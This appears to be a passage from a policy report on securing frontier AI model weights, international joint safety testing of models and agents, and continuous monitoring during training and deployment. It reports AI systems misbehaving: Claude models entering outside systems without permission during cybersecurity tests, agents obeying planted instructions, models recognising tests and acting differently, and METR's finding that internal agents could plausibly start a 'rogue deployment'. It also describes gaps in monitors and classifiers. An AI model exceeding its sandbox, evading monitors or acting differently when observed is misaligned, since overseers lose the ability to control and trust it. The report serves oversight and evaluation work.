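Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. To move from SL3 to SL5, a company therefore needs defences against kinds of attack it could previously ignore, not just more of the defences it already has.

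The scores are rounded summaries of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones. RAND also thought it might be underestimating the threat, because states keep their best methods secret and most of their operations never become public. The evidence is most limited for SL4 and SL5, the levels governments care about most.

RAND has since applied the scale's five levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, and listed 44 ways of stealing them. Such insights are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can remember an idea but not terabytes of numbers. Other work focuses on reaching the top level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025), by the lead researcher on the 2024 report, calls for a US national effort to do so. More than 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and the national security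 world have joined a task force to write a technical standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) appeared in March and was updated in June. Its 43 controls build on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so they are easier to use for people who already work with American government systems. The target date is 2028 or 2029. This version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company cannot add a secure facility in the few weeks between discovering a dangerous capability and needing to protect it.

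One proposed control is a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights. *Security Architecture*, a companion text, presents this as a defence that still works when the others have failed. Stealing a two-terabyte model would take less than half an hour over a connection of ten gigabits per second. At one megabit per second it would take about 185 days, giving the company a good chance of noticing.

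A limit on outgoing data must still let the model's answers through. Text takes up little space, but a service with millions of users sends a great deal of it, so busier services need looser limits. Larger transfers between enclosures would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which would slow down a company that moves its models often.

### Limiting who can copy the weights, stage by stage

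A rule that only a few people may copy the weights has to cover every stage of a model's life, not only training, because a thief needs just one unguarded copy. The ETSI standard provides most of the measures this requires, including the inventory, access controls, hashes and logs, but it doesn't limit how many people may copy the weights or how many copies may exist. The table shows how a developer could apply such a limit at each stage and what an auditor could request.

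| Stage | What the developer does | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decides which roles may copy weights and who can approve exceptions | Dated threat model and access plan |
| Data collection | Keeps data suppliers and their software away from the future weight storage | Network diagram and supplier accounts |
| Training | Saves every checkpoint (a copy of the unfinished weights) to approved storage only | Inventory of checkpoints with their hashes; permissions taken from the live system |
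| Testing | Gives testers an interface to the model instead of the file | Testers' access records; result of an attempted download |
| Internal use | Gives staff the same kind of interface and removes rights when they change jobs | Copying rights compared with current staff records |
| Release | Approves each copy sent to a data centre or cloud company | Approvals matched to hashes at the destination; cloud contracts |
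| Operation | Records every attempt to read the full file and investigates unusual transfers | Logs, alerts and notes on what staff did about them |
| Retirement | Deletes all copies or keeps an archive under the same limit | Deletion records checked against the full inventory, including backups |

An auditor learns more from the live permissions than from the written policy. If the plan limits copying to 12 people but 90 accounts have permission, the limit is not being enforced. The auditor can also test the control directly, in minutes, by asking an employee without copying rights to try to copy a harmless test file from the same storage.

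The weakest evidence is the inventory, because an auditor can check only the copies that someone recorded. An engineer may have saved a checkpoint elsewhere to investigate a fault and forgotten about it. RAND lists less secure extra copies among its 38 routes to theft. Searching storage systems for very large files helps, and is easier because frontier models are so large, but it will not find a copy on a disconnected disk.

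Such a limit need not interfere much with ordinary work. As RAND points out, most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole file, so developers can offer interfaces that return answers but resist copying. The engineers who maintain the storage and the software that runs the model do need that access, and a foreign intelligence service would have most reason to bribe them. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

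### Is a baseline enough against a state?

The shared requirements arguably suit a company selling an ordinary chatbot better than one protecting a frontier model. The agencies deliberately made them broad. CISA (2023) announced that the guidelines applied to all types of AI systems, "not just frontier models", and the British government also wanted a baseline for every kind of AI.

The wording of the ETSI standard supports the objection. Its provisions mention model weights by name only once, in a requirement that developers put "proportionate protections" in place if training data or weights could be confidential. The standard does not define "proportionate", and it lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their "corporate risk tolerance". That is sensible when the company bears most of the loss, but a stolen model could help someone attack a hospital or a power grid, and most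 of that loss would fall on people who had no say in the company's risk tolerance.

Frontier companies do not appear to have reached the higher security levels on their own. The speaker in the May 2025 talk *Security* estimated that most were finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put them at about SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, since companies do not publish the details. They are consistent with *After Mythos* (2026), by the US policy institute IAPS, which says that highly capable states and criminals could still exploit most frontier companies.

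AI can also lower a company's security level by making attackers more capable. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built. RAND's levels depend on what each class of attacker can do, and its scores describe 2024. If ten criminals with good AI agents can now do what once took 100 professionals, a company could drop from SL3 to SL2 without changing any of its defences.

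The baseline is still useful to frontier developers. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that the company had given to a contractor, on the day the company announced a limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes people gaining use of the model, but does not mention theft of its weights or suggest that the group needed the resources of a state. Supplier checks and tight access rights are the ordinary measures against this kind of failure, and the ETSI standard already includes both. States can also exploit a careless contractor, so a shielded building gives little protection to a developer that neglects the baseline.

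The criticism is right about what the baseline leaves out. A developer could meet every mandatory requirement in the ETSI standard and still have no defence against a planted employee or secretly altered hardware. Governments could keep the baseline for all AI and also require a named security level once a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. Developers would have to reach that level before training ends, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist.

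Such a requirement would be much harder to share than the guidelines were. Twenty-three agencies could sign the 2023 text partly because it contained nothing secret. The requirements for SL5 come from RAND and a non-profit task force, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that government involvement may eventually be necessary where private measures fall short. A government that helps protect a company's weights will be reluctant to show foreign inspectors how it does this. Its allies may then have to take its word that a developer has reached the required level.

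## Shared safety tests before release

A government that cannot inspect an ally's security arrangements can still repeat that ally's safety tests. If the two countries' institutes get similar scores, each government has some reason to rely on the other's results in future. If the scores differ, the institutes have to find out whether the difference comes from the method, the version of the model or chance.

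The International Network ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Its members cared more about the testing methods than about the models' scores, and for the first two exercises they chose models that anyone could download. The exercises let institutes practise before they test unreleased models, when they may have only a few weeks and little time to debate methods.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
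|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and UK | The same nine as in February |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for leaks and fraud, two for cybersecurity, all anonymous |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 for leaks and fraud |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts per language on five types of harm | 156 leak and fraud tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
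| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | People, with one AI judge for comparison | People, with two AI judges for comparison; for hacking, whether the agent found a hidden text |
| Headline result | Maths scores over 5 points apart until the teams fixed their software | People accepted 85.1% and 73.7% of the two models' responses | The two agents passed 46% and 23% of leak and fraud tasks |

### Small differences in method, large differences in score

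In the first exercise, teams from Singapore, the US and the UK gave the same model a school maths test, with eight worked examples and room to reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Fixing these differences, without changing the model, raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

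In the reading test, some questions have no answer in the text, so the model can fail by inventing one. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for this test. The UK team gave basic instructions and scored 73.3, Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5, and the US team scored 82.7 after spending more time on detailed instructions and asking for step-by-step reasoning. The UK score is roughly what a casual user would get, while the US score is closer to what the model can do. If the US and UK had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80 on a dangerous skill, a gap like this would lead the US to restrict the model and the UK to approve it.

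Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, and people judged whether each response was safe and relevant. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. But on privacy, they did worse in English than in several other languages.

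An accurate translation can still change what a prompt tests. Canadian graders assessed the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and they noticed that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A prompt about copying the poem was supposed to test whether the model would help someone break the law, but copying it was legal in Canada.

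Vij and colleagues also compared the human verdicts with those of an AI judge, a separate language model that grades responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common cause was a response that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The AI judge often accepted such responses because of the warning.

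### The exercise on AI agents

The third exercise was the Network's largest. Participants published it in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity.

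**Leaks and fraud.** Singapore's team took most of the tasks from public test collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as a pretend email account, so that mistakes would not harm anyone. Each task put the agent in one of three situations:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
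- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does the task and does not carry out the instruction.
- The user asks for something harmless that contains a trap. For example, the user wants the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which includes a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

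Model A, a larger closed-weight model, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 14% to 35%. Both did much worse than the chat models in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues treat this only as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent that cannot use its tools fails a harmless task even if it does nothing dangerous, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong for technical reasons. Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. On tasks about leaks, Model B scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that the agent was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A government that saw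 only the overall score could draw the opposite conclusion, so France's team recommended looking at the pass rate for each situation separately.

Translation was harder than in the second exercise because the tools are code. Each team had to decide which parts of the code local programmers would write in their own language. Canada's team left tool names in English, as Farsi-speaking programmers do, but translated the text that the tools handled. Sometimes a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's records, so the agent searched for someone who was not listed. In one Hindi task, an agent caused the same problem by converting the names into English.

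The choice of grader mattered even more than it had for chat. The two AI judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. The testers already knew which of the three situations each task belonged to, but their instructions made the judges work it out themselves. France's team wrote instructions without that step. The AI judges were more lenient than people in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so testers cannot correct for the bias with the same adjustment in every language.

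Human graders did not always agree either. Some thought an agent could send a patient's details to a doctor, while others wanted it to remove the name first. When a case was unclear, some graders chose pass or fail anyway and others marked it "not applicable". The Canadian and French teams also give different English pass rates for Model A, 57.1% and 60%.

**Cybersecurity.** The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models, E and F, on hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Each agent tried every puzzle ten times. The testers then changed one setting at a time and used a statistical model to separate the effect of each setting from the difficulty of the puzzles.

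| Choice | What the testers varied | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Intercode (79 puzzles) or Cybench (40 professional-level puzzles) | The largest effect: in one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode but 10.5% of Cybench |
| Temperature (randomness in choosing each word) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39%; little effect on Model F |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
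| Tools | No Python tool or no command-line tools | No significant effect, but on Intercode without Python the agents used 13 and 120 times as many tokens |
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million or 5 million | Almost none |
| Attempts per puzzle | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off |

The effect of temperature depended on other settings. The testers let Model E choose from every possible next token but restricted Model F to the 64 likeliest, so a high temperature was more likely to make Model E go wrong. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature and still run different tests. The summary of the exercise wrongly identifies Model F as the sensitive one, and UK AISI's web page repeats the error. An institute that relied on either would adjust the wrong model. In its tests on leaks and fraud, Korea's team varied Model A's temperature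 between 0 and 1 and found no significant effect, so a setting that matters in one test may not matter in another.

Some of the failures had little to do with the models' abilities. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues point out that a better agent could often have found another way to the answer, so these faults do not explain every failure.

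Luck also played a large part. On about half of the Intercode puzzles, the same agent with the same settings succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An institute that ran each puzzle only once would get a somewhat different score each time it repeated the test. The main results on leaks and fraud came from a single run in each language.

### When a gap between two scores may be chance

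Suppose two institutes each test a model on 50 tasks. The first finds a success rate of 60% and the second finds 70%. Before looking for a cause, they should work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

The usual measure is the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a result. For a difference between two separate samples, the calculation is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = √0.009 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points.

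The 10-point gap is barely larger than one standard error. If there were no real difference between the two tests, a gap at least this large would still appear about three times in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points in the first institute's favour to 29 in the second's. Each institute would need about 350 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points.

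The institutes can learn more from 50 tasks if they both use the same ones. Some tasks are hard for any agent and lower both scores, so their difficulty cancels out when the institutes compare results task by task. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Second institute: success | Second institute: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **First institute: success** | 29 | 1 |
| **First institute: failure** | 6 | 14 |

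The success rates are still 60% and 70%, but the gap between them comes only from the seven tasks with different outcomes. The standard error is now √(7 − 5²/50) / 50 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percentage points, roughly half the earlier figure.

That formula is only approximate with so few disagreements, but the institutes can calculate the probability exactly. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split of six to one or seven to nil, in either direction, would occur 12.5% of the time. The gap could still be due to chance, but the evidence for a real difference is stronger than before. The institutes also know which seven transcripts to read first, and these might reveal a fault like the one in the maths test.

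Comparing results task by task helps only when the institutes tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their results on each task were unrelated, they would disagree on about 23 tasks on average, and the standard error would return to 9.5 points. Running each task several times also helps because it reduces the effect of luck, but it does not make up for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks.

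In the third exercise, Model A passed 57.1% of the 156 tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If these are treated as separate samples, the 9.7-point difference has a standard error of 5.6 points, so it could plausibly be chance. The Farsi tasks are translations of the English ones, so comparing the results task by task could give a clearer answer.

### What the Network agreed

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

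- Testers should decide what they want to find out before they start.
- They should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
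- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can understand.
- They should give estimates of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

These points address many of the problems in the joint exercises, but they are general. The British and American teams in the reading test could both have followed them and still got different scores, 73.3 and 82.7. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary".

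The members left five questions open. They did not settle whether a test needs a risk model, meaning an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, and they disagreed about how flexible report templates should be. They also did not settle what to test first when resources are limited, how much to publish, or how to test a complete AI system, such as a bank's chatbot, instead of the model inside it.

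In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed advice in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. It separates scoring from prompting, which the first exercise had mixed together. Testers who compare models should always use the same scoring rules and graders. They may use different prompts to find the most that each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

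The Network also asks testers to record which company's servers ran the model, since a model can perform differently on different services. Testers should check AI judges' verdicts against human verdicts on a representative sample. They should report uncertainty and, where possible, calculate in advance how many tasks they need.

The Network recommends that testers tune prompts on most of the tasks and keep the rest, typically 20–30%, for the final result, so that prompts aren't tuned to the questions that decide the score. This is hard to do with a small test. With 50 tasks, only 10 to 15 would be left for the final result. If two institutes scored 60% and 70% on 15 tasks each, the standard error of that 10-point difference would be about 17 points. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more.

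The guide covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A government deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release would want most of this evidence. The Network plans to concentrate on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

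Individual members have proposed answers to some of the open questions. France's institute advises testers to ask first which decision a result will inform, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something. Canada's institute recommends publishing as much as possible but withholding dangerous material, such as working jailbreaks and test questions about biological weapons. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing complete systems because people use applications, not bare models.

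Two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), continued the work on leaks by testing agents for five kinds of leak on 12 routine office and web tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. The tests included no attacker, because the third exercise had shown that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody tried to trick them. A secondary account, TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, gives figures for 660 runs. The best agent met about 85% of the criteria for correct work and 84% of those for safety, but only 40% of its runs were completely correct and completely safe. Two institutes could therefore report 84% and 40% for the same agent if one counted criteria and the other counted whole runs.

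### Testing unreleased models in the UK and the US

The British and American institutes also jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to UK AISI, they published the evaluation on 19 November 2024, a day before the results of the Network's first exercise came out.

Both governments gain this kind of access through agreements with individual companies. On 5 May 2026 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Digital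 Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it renegotiated them to reflect instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and the US AI Action Plan.

A version without safeguards is useful because when a model refuses to write an attack program, testers cannot tell whether it could have written one. This version shows roughly what a thief could do with stolen weights, while the release version shows what an ordinary customer could do. An institute needs both to judge how much protection the safeguards provide. It also needs to know which version another institute tested, or it may think their results conflict when they only had different access.

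Microsoft has partnerships with both institutes, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The two governments can therefore test models from the same company, but an agreement between one institute and one company does not by itself let the institute share its findings with the other government. Joint tests would require agreements that let the institutes share results and logs.

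Access also depends on the companies' consent. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The framework is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly repeatable test may give the wrong answer if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Test designers can easily leave in cues by accident, such as an invented company name or a tool that does not work like the real one. If a model behaves more cautiously during tests, several institutes whose tests contain the same cues could all wrongly find it safe.

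A test can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is, because an agent that believes nothing is at stake might carry out a harmful request that it would refuse in real use. In the third exercise, one task was to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number. The agent did so, described the task as a simulation, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Among the English tasks, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases for Model A and five for Model B in which the agent seemed to know that its surroundings were not real.

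Testers try to remove the cues. In the third exercise, for example, agents used the normal search commands of GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the simulated version did not support them. Seah and colleagues recommend tools that match the real services, which also prevents failures unrelated to safety. Testers can search transcripts for remarks about being in a test, using an AI scanner if there are too many transcripts to read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers to report such remarks with the results and discuss how they might affect the findings. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still looking for ways to measure this.

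Testers can also run each task twice, once with an obvious cue and once without, and compare each pair of results. If the model behaves differently, they learn that the cue matters and roughly how much. They learn less if its behaviour stays the same, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

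## Continuous monitoring during training, internal use and public use

A pre-release test covers one version of a model, with one set of tools, over a few days or weeks. Monitoring means repeating the measurements as the model, its tools and its users change, and acting when a result crosses a threshold set in advance.

Monitoring also picks up rare events. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including such an event, but a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day can expect ten. Real work also contains fewer of the accidental cues that let a model recognise a test. However, a developer that relies on monitoring may learn of a danger only after it has harmed someone.

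### Training

During training, developers can run short capability tests on checkpoints, for example each time the computing power used for the run has doubled, and compare the scores with the thresholds in their safety frameworks. They also need to monitor what the model does. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and many of these tasks involve software tools, so the model can cause damage before its training ends.

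Developers collect monitoring data, and outsiders seldom see it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitoring of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) during training and evaluations. It also covers sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate a model from other systems.

A sandbox can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

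Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company had held the evidence for about seven months, and found it partly because METR was about to receive the data.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 85 working years, so the company had little choice but to use a model. However, a model reviewing transcripts from similar models may miss the same things those models miss, so people still need to check a sample of its findings.

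Monitoring can also slow a training run. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models pursued unintended aims.

### Internal use

Inside an AI company, agents write code and run experiments, sometimes with access to valuable systems. The company can record which files and accounts they use, whether they try to go beyond their task, and whether anyone reads the model weights at an unusual time. It can also track how much of its research the agents do. Its security and safety staff see the detailed records, and outsiders see a summary at most.

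Anthropic uses software that reviews transcripts after an agent has acted, and controls that block an action before it takes effect. Reviewing transcripts is adequate for mistakes that staff can reverse, such as a faulty change to a program. It is little use if an agent has already sent a model's weights to someone else, so actions that nobody can undo need a control that blocks them.

Even a good monitor reveals nothing about agents it does not cover. Anthropic's August report disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An inspector should therefore first ask what share of agent activity the monitor covers. The inspector could check the answer by comparing the company's records of computer use with its list of monitored agents.

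METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a wider study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR confidential information for the study, including how they used the models internally. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. A government that tested only released products could not have reached that conclusion.

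### Public use

After release, a developer that keeps a model's weights private can look for patterns of misuse, such as one customer opening many accounts to ask parts of the same dangerous question. It can also send the model a fixed set of prompts before and after each update to check whether the model's behaviour has changed. The developer's misuse team sees the flagged conversations. A bank or hospital that builds on the model sees only its own users' activity, and governments mostly see what the developer publishes.

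Developers do much of this monitoring with classifiers, automated filters that look for dangerous requests or answers. A classifier may raise no alarms because nobody is misusing the model or because the classifier is not working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap affecting chemical and biological risks, which the company had not noticed earlier. A developer can find such gaps sooner by regularly sending known dangerous examples through the system.

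### Readings that trigger action

Qiao and colleagues recommend matching the response to the type of harm. For harms that build up slowly, they suggest sustained monitoring and early adjustment. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to have less drastic options in addition to a shutdown, such as handing control to a person, reducing what the system can do or returning to an earlier version.

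| Stage | Reading | Who sees it first | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A checkpoint scores close to a dangerous-capability threshold | Evaluation team | Run the full evaluation before training continues |
| Training | The model reaches a system outside its sandbox | Security team | Pause the run and search earlier logs |
| Internal use | An agent tries to use an account that its task does not require | Security team | Block the action and reduce the agent's permissions |
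| Internal use | Agents are running without monitoring | Security team | Stop them until monitoring works |
| Public use | Confirmed misuse of one kind doubles within a month | Misuse team | Retest the safeguards and restrict the feature involved |
| Public use | An update makes the model comply with more harmful requests | Release team | Return to the earlier version and repeat the tests |
| Any | Staff can no longer control what the model is doing | Senior manager on call | Shut the model down and tell the authorities |

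The score that triggers a full evaluation should be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, scores rise by about 5 points between checks, and a short test can be wrong by 4 points. If the developer waits for a reading of 60%, the model may already be well past the threshold, so the developer should start the full evaluation at about 51%.

Triggers are also weak if the company can change or ignore them. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's latest scaling policy had dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company could not give enough assurance about risk, and that its separate compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a threshold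 measures the wrong thing, but it also lets a company relax a limit just as a model reaches it.

The Paris Declaration has a similar weakness. Developers committed to having shutdown mechanisms, but they did not agree on any monitoring result that would oblige them to use one. In the version from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, developers also recognise the importance of "real-time monitoring of emergent capabilities" but do not promise to do it.

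### Monitoring duties in law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out the most detailed monitoring duties. Signatories with the riskiest models must run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout the lifecycle. Each company chooses its own trigger points, which can be defined by time, computing power, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model. Two signatories can therefore both follow the code but check their models at very different intervals.

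After release, signatories must gather evidence about whether the risks are still acceptable. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, reviews of public forums and log analysis that protects privacy. Where the code calls for independent evaluators, signatories must give them free access to the model.

The European Commission's AI Office receives the developer's report on the model, but not a continuous feed of logs. A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. It must update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

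California's SB 53 sets a shorter interval for internal use. It requires large developers to submit summaries of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law does not specify what they must measure.

China's interim measures focus more on users than South Korea's monitoring duty does, which concerns safety incidents. A provider that finds someone using its service illegally must act, for example by warning the user, restricting functions or suspending the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities.

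### What METR found at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's claims several times in 2026. In March, METR (2026) mainly disagreed with the company about how likely its alignment assessment was to detect a model with harmful aims. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. A METR staff member also spent three weeks testing part of the company's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. A pilot exercise at OpenAI had a similar result, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

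**The October review.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the safeguards and training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the confidential version of the August report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

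The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report and called their own work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' finding still matters to other governments, because the public version would have given them too favourable a view of the monitoring. A safety argument that relies on a model's limited abilities also weakens as models become more capable, so monitoring must provide more of the protection.

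In its November assessment, METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

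METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. If the central estimate is right, the six months between the EU's updates now cover about as much of Anthropic's progress on these tasks as a year did at the earlier pace.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not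 discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

The assessment also showed how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but judged that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Part of the difficulty was that more capable models no longer scored clearly higher on the company's best tests in this area.

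### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Outsiders could interpret such readings earlier if they worked at the company all year. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished models, report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

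In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for possible legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. It includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. An authority would struggle to enforce such a wait without someone inside the company who could see what the model was doing.

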